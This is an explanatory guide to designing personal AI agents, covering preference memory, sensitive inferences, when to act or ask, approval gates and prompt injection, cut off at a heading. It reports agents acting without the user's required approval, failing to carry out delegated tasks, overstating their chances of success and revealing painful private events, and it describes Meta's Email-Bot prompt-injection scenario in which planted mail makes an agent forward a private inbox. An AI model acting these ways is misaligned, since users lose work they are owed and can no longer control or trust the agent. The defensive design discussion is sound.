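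In January, Ana's agent reviews four flights of two to three hours, on all of which she chose an aisle seat, and records "prefers aisle seats". The entry is too broad because the evidence covers only short daytime flights, but this causes no problems as long as Ana flies only to places like Vienna and Madrid.

In April she flies to Madrid with her nephew and takes the middle seat so that he can have the window. The agent should keep this choice in the record of that trip and leave her profile unchanged. One exception with an obvious cause, here the second passenger on the booking, is weak evidence against four consistent choices.

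In June the agent books an aisle seat on an overnight flight to São Paulo, and Ana changes it to a window so that she can lean on the wall and sleep. The agent has no record of why she changed it. It replaces the entry with "prefers window seats" and, in July, proposes a window seat to Vienna. It has now twice made the mistake of applying a choice about one kind of flight to all flights.

When Ana rejects the July seat, the agent can follow Fleming and Cohen's design and show her the two conflicting sets of choices. It offers her a narrow rule, "window on overnight flights, aisle otherwise", and a general one, "always aisle". This is better than simply switching back to "aisle", which could get her next overnight flight wrong. Ana picks the narrow rule. The entry now has a condition and a date, and its source is her own statement instead of an inference.

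### Stale facts

A user's preferences can change within months. Jiang and colleagues followed 1,554 sustained interests over 30 days. Users kept returning to 77% of them, 13% faded, 8% were new and growing, and about 1% were short bursts. Most stored preferences will therefore hold for a month, but the fading ones are hard to notice because a user who loses interest in something simply stops mentioning it.

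The benchmark tests this with short-term interests that have ended, such as planning a cruise. With a running note, GPT-5.5 used the outdated interest in 25.7% of cases. With retrieved facts, it did so in 51.4%, because a search for facts about cruises finds the old plan even if it is no longer current. Agents that searched the files used the outdated interest in 37–40% of cases. Users can recognise the problem when an agent makes suggestions that would have been good a few months ago. The best control is an expiry date set when the agent stores the fact. For example, "Is planning a trip to São Paulo" should expire on the date of the return flight. For lasting preferences, the agent can ask for confirmation when an old entry is about to affect something expensive.

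Maes's agents deleted their oldest example when memory was full. This helps an agent adapt to new habits, but it can also discard a rare example that is still valid, such as Ana's one overnight flight.

### Someone else's preferences

An agent can mistakenly record someone else's preference as its user's. Suppose Ana's agent reads in her mail that Joana doesn't eat meat. If it stores "vegetarian" without Joana's name, it may order Ana a vegetarian meal on her next flight. Shared accounts cause the same problem, because a partner's films or a child's games can appear in Ana's history. The sign of this error is an entry recorded with high confidence that Ana never stated and that fits someone she knows. Viewing the profile helps only if each entry shows its source. Ana can then assign the entry to Joana, which is better than deleting it because she still wants the agent to remember Joana's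 diet.

Designers sometimes use other people's data to help an agent that has no history yet. *Collaborative Interface Agents*, from Maes's group, describes a test with the mail of two graduate students it calls Calvin and Hobbes. Calvin's new agent needed about 40 examples before it could make suggestions consistently. When it could consult Hobbes's experienced agent, it made accurate predictions with high confidence from the start. Both students filed messages from a music mailing list the same way, but Hobbes deleted personal messages after reading them, while Calvin filed his. An agent that always copied Hobbes would have deleted mail that Calvin wanted to keep. Calvin's agent reduced this risk by adjusting its trust in Hobbes's agent each time Calvin acted on a message.

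Xuan and colleagues train an assistant on 1,000 simulated people and then adapt it to each user with simple feedback. The 34 participants in their study reported more satisfaction and trust as the assistant adapted. Defaults learned from simulated people are useful in the first weeks, but the profile should mark them as guesses, and the agent should replace them as soon as the user says or does something different. In MIT Media Lab's *AI agents are here. How much should we let them do*, Maes warns that agents still resort to biased assumptions even though the underlying models have improved.

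### Sensitive inferences

An agent can harm a user by mentioning something true about them. If Ana has lost a pregnancy, her mail, calendar and searches probably show it, and her agent could hurt her by offering to look for prams or by sending a message of sympathy. PersonaMem-v3 tests whether agents avoid such mentions, using invented life events on fifteen topics, including miscarriage, divorce, job loss and recovery from addiction. In one test, the user has asked for nothing and the agent should not bring up the event. In another, the user asks an ordinary question and the answer should leave the event out. A third test, for comparison, gives the agent no reason to write to the user.

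| Model and source of information | Stays silent when nothing has happened | Stays silent about a sensitive event | Leaves the event out of an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, entire history | 47.2% | 49.7% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.5, running note | 48.0% | 38.2% | 63.1% |
| GPT-5.5, retrieved facts | 43.7% | 41.4% | 58.4% |
| GPT-5.5, file search | 42.5% | 32.4% | 70.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, entire history | 85.2% | 61.1% | 38.0% |
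| Gemini 3.5 Flash, running note | 81.0% | 64.1% | 60.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, file search | 89.4% | 60.9% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, file search | 79.1% | 47.7% | 77.3% |

The best agent stayed silent about a sensitive event in only 64.1% of cases. Opus almost always kept quiet when nothing had happened, but much less often when the history contained something painful. GPT-5.5 with file search was fairly good at leaving the event out of its answers but the worst at not raising it unprompted, so a user can't judge an agent's discretion from its answers alone. The events were invented and newer models have since come out, so the exact percentages matter less than the gaps between the columns.

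Changing what the model reads can help, though not with every model. Gemini leaked private matters in 36.6% of its answers on this test when it read the entire history, and in 6.5% when it read a running note. For GPT-5.5, the note made almost no difference to answers and made unprompted messages worse. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 treats whatever is in the note as safe to use.

GUM is designed to keep sensitive material out of the profile. Before it stores an observation, a model assesses what the information is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether the user would expect it to go there. In Shaikh and colleagues' example, a professor types a banking password and the system blocks it, using stored statements about him, including that he discusses money only with his spouse. The filter thus relies on another private fact about him to protect his password, and it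 can make mistakes, as any model can.

Ana can tell her agent not to bring up a subject, or she can have it forget what it has stored. Muse accepts requests to forget specific things. Deletion is safer because a model can't repeat what it doesn't receive, but it may not follow a request to avoid a subject. In PersonaMem-v3's test of holding back in awkward situations, which includes such explicit requests, agents scored between 59.7% and 83.4%. But if the agent can still read the mail that led to the inference, it may make the same inference again. Ana would also have to exclude those messages, for example by moving them to a folder the agent can't open, if her mail service allows that.

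### The agent's own choices read back as taste

After July, Ana's agent books an aisle seat on ten more daytime flights. She approves each booking quickly, looking mainly at the price and departure time. If the agent records these as ten times Ana chose the aisle, its evidence for the preference more than triples, although she didn't choose any of those seats. The same kind of feedback distorts a recommender's data, because users can click only on what they see. It can affect an agent more strongly because the agent also makes the purchase.

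Maes and Kozierok's agent added a case to its memory only after the user had approved the action. But a user's approval of a whole booking is weak evidence that they wanted each detail in it. Jiang and colleagues use a stricter test when they infer motives from behaviour. Their model has to check whether a trend, a passing mood or "algorithmic exposure" (the person engaged with something because a platform kept showing it) explains the behaviour better.

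This error is hard to see from outside because the bookings look consistent and Ana has no complaint. In the profile, the sign is confidence that keeps rising without any new statement or correction from her. To fix this, the system should record who made each choice and give the agent's own picks no weight. The agent can also occasionally show Ana an aisle and a window seat at the same price and let her choose, which would give it evidence that doesn't come from its own guesses.

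## Deciding whether the agent should stay silent, prepare, suggest or act

With a correct preference profile, Ana's agent can pick the right seat on a flight, but it still has to decide whether to book the flight, suggest it, prepare the details in case she asks, or stay silent. Booking the flight saves her half an hour if she wants it, but costs her money if she has changed her mind about the trip.

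### Horvitz's rule

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) proposed deciding case by case whether software should take the initiative, a question Shneiderman and Maes had debated two years earlier. His example was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's Outlook mail program. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

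Let p be the probability that the user has a particular goal. The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the software either acts or stays silent, so there are four possible outcomes. Each has a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two utilities, weighted by probability:

expected utility of acting = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

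expected utility of silence = p × u(silent, goal) + (1 − p) × u(silent, no goal)

The software should act when the first is higher. Let B be the gain from a wanted action, u(act, goal) − u(silent, goal), and L the loss from an unwanted one, u(silent, no goal) − u(act, no goal). The two options are equally good when p × B = (1 − p) × L, which gives the threshold:

p* = L ÷ (L + B)

If an unwanted action does as much harm as a wanted one does good, the agent should act when the probability that the user wants the action is above 0.5. If the harm is nine times the good, the threshold is 0.9.

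Horvitz then added the option of asking the user. A needless question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but asking is also less useful than doing what the user wants. Suppose a friend emails Ana about a concert in Porto on Saturday, and her agent could buy her a refundable train ticket. The utilities below are assumptions.

| | Ana wants to go | Ana doesn't want to go |
|---|---|---|
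| Buy the ticket | 1 | 0 |
| Ask her | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Stay silent | 0.4 | 1 |

Silence is still worth 0.4 if she wants to go, because she can buy the ticket herself. The expected utilities are:

buy: p

ask: 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.7 + 0.1p

stay silent: 0.4p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.6p

Silence and asking are equally good at p = 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43, and asking and buying are equally good at p = 0.7 ÷ 0.9 = 0.78. The agent should therefore stay silent below 0.43, ask between 0.43 and 0.78, and buy above 0.78. If it couldn't ask, it should stay silent below 0.63 and buy above it.

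Now suppose the ticket is non-refundable, so that buying it by mistake is worth −4 instead of 0. The expected utility of buying becomes p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4, which overtakes asking only at 4.7 ÷ 4.9 = 0.96. The lower threshold stays at 0.43 because it compares silence with asking. (Horvitz's utilities run from 0 to 1. Adding 4 to every number in the example and dividing by 5 puts them on that scale without changing the thresholds.)

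The thresholds also depend on the user's situation. If Ana is concentrating on something else, an unwanted action does more harm, so the threshold for acting rises. If she is in a hurry, staying silent when she needs help does more harm, so the threshold falls.

The user's goal may also be fairly clear while the details are uncertain. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and let the user choose. Horvitz recommends doing less but doing it correctly, because the user then has less to undo. Ana's agent could similarly show her Saturday's trains instead of picking one.

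Horvitz's three options don't include preparing silently, which uses computing power but none of Ana's attention. In the example, finding suitable trains and saving them might be worth 0.6 if she wants to go and 0.95 if she doesn't, so its expected utility is 0.95 − 0.35p. With the refundable ticket, the agent should do nothing when p is below 0.20, prepare from 0.20 to 0.56, ask from 0.56 to 0.78, and buy above 0.78. It therefore prepares in some cases where it would otherwise have stayed silent and in others where it would have asked.

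### Calibrated probabilities

The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. When a calibrated agent puts the probability of a goal at 0.8, the user has that goal about 80% of the time. Suppose Ana's agent puts the probability that she wants the non-refundable ticket at 0.97, but is right only 77% of the time when it is that confident. The agent buys the ticket, which has an expected utility of 5 × 0.77 − 4 = −0.15, although asking would have had an expected utility of 0.78.

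Horvitz's equations also assign a fixed value to an action the user wants, but an agent that has to work through a dozen web pages may fail at it. The agent therefore needs to estimate a second probability, that it will do the task correctly. Language models tend to overestimate this probability. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1's confidence exceeded its success rate on all five benchmarks. The average gap ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and method.

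Long tasks make this harder. If each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of success, the whole task would succeed about 60% of the time. But *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that errors at different steps are related, so multiplying the steps' probabilities can give the wrong chance of success for the task, even if each one is calibrated. In their experiments, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number.

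Training and prompting can improve these estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training an agent on whether its past attempts succeeded, which made a weak agent's confidence a reliable early signal. Kaddour and colleagues got their best calibration by prompting the model to look for bugs in the work instead of asking whether it would succeed.

Estimates of facts about the user may be easier to calibrate. When Shaikh and colleagues asked people to check their user model's statements about them, the model's Brier score was 0.17. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so 0 is perfect and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. Most of the error came from underconfidence, which makes an agent ask when it could have acted and usually does less harm than acting when it should have asked.

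Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, show what happens when a precise rule uses poor probabilities. Their system estimates how likely the user is to need help and how likely the user is to accept an offer. It intervenes if:

probability of acceptance ≥ cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + probability of need × cost of missed help)

If a false alarm is as bad as a missed chance to help, and the user certainly needs help, the threshold is 0.5. If the probability of need is only 0.25, the threshold rises to 0.8. The researchers tested the formula on 233 sequences of user activity and measured F1, a score out of 100 that rewards both offering wanted help and avoiding false alarms. With a model's uncalibrated probabilities, the formula scored 70.3, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 scored 80.7. After the researchers trained the model for the task and calibrated its probabilities,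 the system with the formula scored 86.6. A designer who has not checked an agent's calibration should therefore start with a fixed threshold.

### The user's own costs

Someone also has to supply the utilities. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the thresholds for asking and acting directly, as users of Maes's agents could. Most people would find it hard to say whether an unwanted train ticket is worth −4 or −2, but easier to say how many wanted tickets would make up for one unwanted ticket. In the version of the rule without asking, the threshold depends only on L ÷ B, so an answer of nine gives a threshold of 0.9.

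In Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built, a language model estimates the drawbacks and benefits from what the system has recorded about the user, so the user doesn't have to choose numbers. But so many suggestions passed the test that the researchers limited them to one a minute. Horvitz's rule treats each decision separately, even though the fifth suggestion in a minute is worth less than the first. Gumbo carried out suggestions by itself only when this had no irreversible side effects. For example, it could search for suit rentals but not order a suit.

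The harm done by missed help and by false alarms also changes over time. Fu and colleagues' system treats both as fixed, but they acknowledge that missed help does more harm near a deadline and that a false alarm does less when the user is visibly stuck. An agent that applied Ana's ordinary settings on the evening before a flight would wait too long to contact her.

### The cost of an interruption

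Help that a user wants can still come at a bad moment. In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) restate Horvitz's rule for programmers' assistants and subtract a separate penalty for interruption, which depends on the person and the phase of work. LookOut used a simpler method. It waited longer before offering help with long messages, because Horvitz's team had measured reading times and found that people spent longer on these before opening the calendar.

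Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive Service Agents* that waiting also has value, because the agent may learn something in the meantime. If the fare to Porto is good until noon tomorrow, Ana may answer her friend's email before then, and the agent will no longer have to guess.

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a user's attention an agent's questions take and what they achieve. It tested eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks with simulated users who revealed their preferences only when asked. Each question counted as one unit of attention, plus up to one unit if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. When human annotators judged which of two conversations with the same number of questions was more tiring, they agreed with this measure 75% of the time, excluding ties. Unnecessary questions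 made a conversation tiring, while the length of the questions mattered little.

Without a limit, the agents asked 2.84 questions per session. A cap of one question reduced the demand on users' attention by 73% and the task score by 7.1 points, while a cap of three reduced them by 36% and 2.8 points. The cap of one preserved only 49% of the improvement that came from asking questions, and the cap of three preserved 80%. The capped agents kept 86–94% of their uncapped scores, but those percentages make the caps look better than they are because agents that asked nothing already did fairly well.

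Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the cost by only 16%. The researchers also tried a rule similar to Horvitz's, comparing the expected value of each question with its cost, but it didn't reduce the total cost. The idea may still be sound, since the problem could be the model's estimates of that value. A hard cap doesn't need such estimates.

A cap limits the number of questions but doesn't make them better. On telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5 points over asking nothing, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When agents checked each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, the demand on the user's attention fell by another 13% and the score dropped only a little. Without that record, checking the questions made the results worse for the same demand on attention. If Ana has already told her agent that she can't leave before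 noon on Saturday, it should look that up before asking about trains.

### Proactivity-Gym

In September 2026, Oh and colleagues published Proactivity-Gym, a simulation in which they tested how well agents make such decisions. They divide the design of unprompted help into five choices, shown here with Ana's cancelled flight.

| Choice | Options | The cancelled flight |
|---|---|---|
| Task scope | The user's current task or a separate one | Separate, since Ana is at dinner |
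| When the user will need the result | Now, later in the same period of activity, or after it | After dinner, before Thursday's flight |
| What starts the work | A request, an outside event, or the agent's own review | The airline's email |
| When to do the work | While the user is active or during idle time | At once, because seats may sell out |
| Intervention depth | Prepare, suggest or execute | Suggest |

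The simulation has 124 tasks across ten scenarios, each covering seven to ten days of a user's life. In one, Jordan asks whether a computer monitor really costs £150. The agent should also find that the monitor needs a £10 cable and offer a plan for buying both. Later it has to check stock, deal with the delivery of a wrong cable and notice a price drop. The agent's earlier actions determine which of these tasks arise.

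Each scenario has three versions of the user. In Jordan's case, the Reviewer wants to approve both the saved plan and the purchase. The Planner lets the agent save the plan without asking, but not buy anything. The Operator also lets it spend the £160. All three want to approve claims for a replacement or refund. Buying without asking is therefore right only for the Operator.

Oh and colleagues combined nine models with up to three harnesses each, giving 23 combinations, and ran each one 90 times. They measured task capability by checking whether the agent had looked up the right information, met the requirements and produced useful work. Timing was a stricter test. In each scenario two tasks competed for limited time or resources, and the agent got credit only if it chose the urgent one and explicitly put off the other. The depth score is the share of tasks in which the agent prepared, suggested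 or executed as the user wanted. Finally, two language models rated how much a user would trust the agent. Some of the results were:

| Model and harness | Task capability (0–100) | Timing | Depth matched | Trust rated by models (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 67.4 | 62.2% | 50.5% | 4.15 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 62.7 | 41.1% | 54.3% | 4.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenClaw | 57.4 | 25.6% | 51.6% | 3.95 |
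| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 50.0 | 10.0% | 51.3% | 3.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenClaw | 56.7 | 19.4% | 50.2% | 3.86 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Codex | 14.4 | 0.6% | 44.0% | 2.13 |

Claude Opus 5 averaged 65.1 for task capability, 51.7% for timing and 52.4% for depth across two harnesses, Claude Code and OpenClaw. No other model averaged more than 20% for timing. Opus 5's timing score was 21 percentage points higher with OpenClaw than with Claude Code, but its depth score was slightly lower.

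The timing scores partly reflect the test's scoring rule, which gave zero to an agent that did the urgent task and never mentioned the other. Across all combinations, agents chose the urgent task 44% of the time but explicitly postponed the other only 11% of the time. An agent that didn't mention the second task may have had its priorities right, but its user wouldn't know whether it still planned to do that task.

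Better models improved much less on depth than on the tasks themselves. Opus 5 scored more than four times as high as the small Qwen model on task capability, but matched the wanted depth only about ten percentage points more often. Switching GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex from no reasoning to the highest setting raised its capability score from 50.0 to 58.9 but hardly changed its depth score. A more capable agent therefore isn't necessarily better at judging how far it may go. Stronger models have come out since, and their results could differ.

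When the user had fully delegated a task, the agents made no valid attempt to execute it 77% of the time, and even Opus 5 made none 46% of the time. In HALO, by contrast, annotators had mostly rejected help because it came too early or went too far. A single autonomy switch can't correct both errors, since an agent can evidently do too much when nobody has asked for help and too little when the user has authorised it to act.

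The models that rated trust mostly missed these errors. They gave Opus 5 an average of 4.25 out of 5, although it chose the wrong depth in almost half of the tasks. Their ratings followed task capability much more closely than depth, so a high rating from a language model is weak evidence that people would trust the agent.

### How 30 people judged timing and depth

Oh and colleagues also had 30 people review 14 scenarios, including four logs of an agent's behaviour over a week. The reviewers were eight undergraduates, 16 graduate students and six working professionals. All were familiar with language models, and 26 had used agents.

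Timing affected whether they wanted help. They accepted correct help only 26.7% of the time if it competed with their current work, for example by using up an AI allowance they needed before a deadline. They accepted help prepared during idle time 97.8% of the time, even if they would have to correct it the next morning. This difference doesn't measure timing alone, because the two questions offered different alternatives. Accepting the competing help meant delaying current work, while refusing the overnight help meant making the material themselves.

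In a separate comparison, the immediate help required only ten minutes of review and did not put deadlines or resources at risk, yet participants still preferred idle-time help 64.4% of the time. One participant who preferred immediate help said that an agent working overnight might go in the wrong direction with nobody there to correct it. This is a good reason to limit overnight work to preparation, which the user can discard.

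The four logs were used to test how trust is affected when an agent does more or less than the user wants. In one, a language student asks the agent always to get confirmation before adding a review session to the calendar. The agent does so on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session and a reminder without asking, then reports what it did. The slot is free and the details are correct, so its only fault is not asking.

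Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after days 2, 4 and 7. On average, trust fell by 1.86 points when an agent that had respected the user's wishes stopped doing so, and rose by 1.27 when an agent that had ignored those wishes began to respect them. In the log where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, even though participants rated the appropriateness of the last action at 4.71. One participant explained that "there is no guarantee it will not repeat the earlier behavior".

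Unnecessary questions also reduced trust. One participant wrote of an agent that kept requesting approval for a task the user had delegated, "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice." But participants seemed to object more to agents that acted without permission. When the user wanted to approve actions first, 68.3% of choices favored an agent that asked but left out a detail over one that did complete work without asking. When the user had delegated the task, only 15.0% favored an agent that acted as told but left out a detail over one that asked unnecessarily but did complete work.

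The participants imagined being the user and read about a week of events in a survey that took about an hour. They didn't lose money or have to apologise to a friend, and their trust had no time to recover through ordinary use. At least one survey page reminded them of their earlier rating, which may have influenced the next one. Thirty people with technical experience are also too few and too similar to represent Muse's users. The study is reasonable evidence that unauthorised actions reduce trust even when they turn out well, but exactly how much trust is lost and recovered is uncertain.

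### Setting the depth task by task

Ana should set the depth separately for each kind of task, and each kind should be narrow enough that its mistakes are about equally serious. "Email" is too broad, because it covers both confirming a dentist's appointment and answering her employer. For each task, she can estimate how much harm a wrong action would do and what she would lose if the agent only prepared or suggested.

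| Task | Cost of a wrong action | Starting depth | When to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather papers for a meeting | Some computing power | Prepare | To suggest, if she often asks for them |
| Add a booked flight to her calendar | A quick correction | Execute | Already at the highest level |
| Move a lunch with Joana | An annoyed friend | Suggest | After about a dozen good proposals in a row |
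| Buy a non-refundable ticket | The fare | Suggest | Probably never |

A new agent should generally start with little autonomy. It has little evidence about its user, and Xuan and colleagues warn that early mistakes can be especially damaging to trust. *Vision* (2026) suggests a similar approach for a home assistant, which might only suggest adjusting the lights the first time, then adjust them by itself once it has repeatedly seen what the user prefers in the same situation.

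Ana can use the thresholds to estimate how much experience with the agent is enough. If its proposals were right only 78% of the time, the threshold for the refundable ticket, it would have about a 5% chance of getting 12 right in a row. A dozen good proposals in a row are therefore fairly strong evidence that it has passed that threshold. For the non-refundable ticket, where the threshold is 96%, she would need more than 70 in a row. This assumes that the cases are similar and independent, and that she reads each proposal instead of approving it out of habit.

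Few people buy 70 similar tickets in a year, so experience alone will seldom justify letting an agent take expensive actions without asking. Reducing the cost of mistakes often helps more. If Ana's agent buys only refundable tickets, a wrong purchase costs her much less, and a dozen good proposals may be enough for her to let it buy without asking.

The agent shouldn't raise its own limit when it reaches that number. Tang and colleagues recommend keeping a record of permissions separate from the agent's guesses about the user. The record lists what the agent may do, with what, for what purpose and until when, and it changes only when the user explicitly grants, changes or withdraws a permission. After Ana accepts twelve proposals, the agent has reason to ask her, "Should I move lunches with Joana without checking from now on?", but it should keep suggesting until she says yes.

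After she raises the depth, Ana should check that the agent uses the new permission, since the agents in Proactivity-Gym often did not. If it keeps asking, she can restate the permission more precisely, such as "Move lunches with Joana to any free weekday, and tell me afterwards."

If the agent does something she didn't want, she should lower the depth for that task at once and start the count again. If the agent had permission but moved the lunch to a bad time, its understanding of her preferences or its reading of the calendar needs fixing. If it didn't have permission, the harness should have stopped it, and she should lower the depth of other tasks that rely on the same control until somebody fixes it.

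The count is also weaker evidence when circumstances change. If the agent has handled twelve lunches with Joana well, that is little evidence that it will handle lunch with a new client well. After a major update to the model or harness, Ana should set high-stakes tasks back to "suggest" until she has seen some new proposals.

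## Choosing which actions need the user's approval

A depth setting covers a whole task, but one task can include actions with very different risks. Suppose Ana lets her agent move lunches with Joana without asking. To move one, it reads Ana's calendar, writes to Joana, changes the table booking and sometimes gives up a €20 deposit. Ana may want the agent to ask before it gives up the deposit but not hear about the rest. She can use an approval gate, which holds an action until a rule or the user allows it, but she has to decide which actions it should hold.

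### Four questions about each action

Ana can sort actions by asking whether anyone can undo them, how much harm a mistake would do, what private information they reveal, and whom else they affect. She uses the answers to put each action into one of four classes. The agent takes "automatic" actions and only records them. It takes "notify" actions and then tells her, which helps only if there is still time to reverse them. The gate holds "approve" actions until she says yes. The agent can't take "never" actions even if she taps "yes", so she has to do them herself.

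| | Automatic | Notify | Approve | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo it? | It changes nothing | The agent can, by itself | Only with somebody else's help, or nobody can | Nobody can, and the damage would be severe |
| What would a mistake cost? | Nothing she would notice | A little time or money | More than she has agreed to risk | More than she could afford to lose |
| What private information leaves? | None | What the recipient already has | Something new to the recipient | Passwords, reset codes, identity documents |
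| Whom else does it affect? | Nobody | Somebody who knows her and can easily object | Somebody who will rely on it | Somebody whose safety depends on it |

The strictest of the four answers determines an action's class. For example, the agent has to ask before giving a stranger Ana's home address because she can't take it back, even though sharing it costs nothing. If she averaged the answers, the low cost would offset the fact that sharing the address can't be undone.

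| Action | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search her mail for a booking number | Automatic | It changes nothing, and the results stay with the agent |
| Archive old promotional emails | Notify | The agent can put them back |
| Move lunch with Joana within agreed limits | Notify | Joana can object, and lunch can move again |
| Delete the promotional emails for good | Approve | Nobody can restore them |
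| Pay an €80 deposit | Approve | A refund depends on the restaurant |
| Give a buyer her home address | Approve | She can't take it back |
| Change the recovery address of her email account | Never | Whoever controls that address can take over the account |

The "never" class keeps Ana from approving an action by accident, which could happen if the agent asked her each time. These actions are so rare that doing them by hand takes little of her time.

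An agent can often move an action into a milder class by doing it differently. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. A user asks for help cleaning up an inbox by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional emails. The model should offer to archive the emails instead of deleting them, and to show the list of newsletters before it unsubscribes from any. OpenAI prefers actions the model can reverse itself to those the user would have to reverse.

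Products often start with a simpler division. Mistral's *Safety and approvals*, a guide to the French company's agent, separates read-only tools from those that create, update, delete, send or post. Mistral considers read-only tools usually safe to authorise in advance, and recommends manual approval for the others until the user trusts the connector. This is a reasonable starting point, but it groups very different actions together, such as saving a comment and deleting a customer in Linear, a project-tracking service.

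Reading can also reveal private information. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks about a tax credit and includes a social security number. The model finds a page that recommends checking eligibility by opening a web address that includes the number. Opening the address looks like reading a page, but it also sends the number to whoever runs the site. The gate therefore has to check what a request contains as well as which tool it uses.

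Small actions can add up, too. A €15 purchase might only need a notification, but twenty of them in a week cost €300. The gate should keep a running total and hold the next purchase once the total reaches a cap.

### Limits the model learns in training

Developers can train a model to observe limits on its actions, or enforce those limits with a gate outside the model. OpenAI's 2025 Spec requires the model and the user to share an understanding of the "scope of autonomy", which covers the smaller goals the model may pursue, the money, time and data it may use, and the points at which it must pause.

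OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for a business trip to London and tells the model to book everything. The model first replies with how it understands the request: a nonstop flight, three nights near Canary Wharf, a total budget of $4,000, and 24 hours to finish. If the user agrees, the model can make all the bookings without asking again. It may not go beyond the agreed scope, even if that seems to be in the user's interest. For example, it can advise a user who is having trouble with a colleague, but it must not write to the colleague on its own initiative.

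OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The new version adds that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly, and that it should check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection.

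OpenAI's example of such a request is asking the model to send an angry email. The model can point out that the user may regret sending it, but must not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as "a decision the user has already made". The same distinction between a predicted decision and an actual one limits Horvitz's rule, which compares the expected values of acting and asking. An agent can use the rule to choose among actions that Ana has authorised, but it can't treat a payment as authorised because there is a 97% chance that she would approve it.

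The new version also lets users explicitly override the guidance on side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although Anthropic's model Claude Opus judged that it makes no practical difference.

The new Spec also has more guidance on private information. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a user who asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. ChatGPT should not mention the pregnancy that the user confided in a different conversation. Protecting this kind of information is harder than blocking passwords, because the user might want to tell one colleague about the pregnancy but not the others.

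Anthropic's constitution of January 2026, which describes the conduct it wants from its Claude models, asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Anthropic recognises that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so it wants Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as making its choices easy to reverse. But it wants Claude to be especially careful just before a destructive action, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay.

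These documents describe what the companies are aiming for, and the models don't always comply. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes that OpenAI admits its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons. Training can lag behind a new version or accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and it can't cover every situation. A model may also do the right thing in training for reasons that cause it to do the wrong thing in a new situation. So if a mistake would be expensive, Ana needs a limit that still holds when the model misjudges.

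### Prompt injection and the Rule of Two

A model can also fail because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email or web page. The harness can label this text as coming from outside, and OpenAI trains its models to give such text no authority by default. But the model reads Ana's request and the attacker's text together, and nothing guarantees that it will distinguish between them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes prompt injection as a fundamental, unsolved weakness of all language models.

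Meta illustrates the danger with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. An attacker sends the user a spam email that tells Email-Bot to collect the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The attack works only if Email-Bot can read a stranger's message, reach private mail and send it out, which are the three powers in the Rule of Two. Meta allows an agent to have all three if it is supervised by a person or by some other reliable check.

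Ana could limit any of the three powers in her own mail agent, at different costs:

| What she limits | How | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Text from strangers | The agent reads mail only from senders she trusts | News from anyone she hasn't listed, such as a new restaurant |
| Private data | The agent has no access to her real inbox | Nearly everything she wanted a mail agent for |
| Sending and changing things | The agent writes only to people she trusts, or after she has checked the draft | Some speed and attention |

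Limiting what the agent can send is usually the most practical choice for mail. A list of trusted senders is less safe than it looks, because a friend can unknowingly forward a hostile message.

An agent can switch between combinations of powers within a session if each switch prevents an attacker from completing the steps of an attack. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Ana's agent could likewise compare restaurants on the web, then lose its connection to outside sites before it searches her mail for her friends' diets. It could show her its choice, but she would have to make the booking herself or start a new session for the agent to make it.

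Meta admits that its rule fits some uses badly, including background work where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. Personal agents do much of their work in the background. An agent that answers mail while Ana is asleep has to leave some replies until morning, send them without her approval, or rely on some other check.

### Sentinel, a gate outside the model

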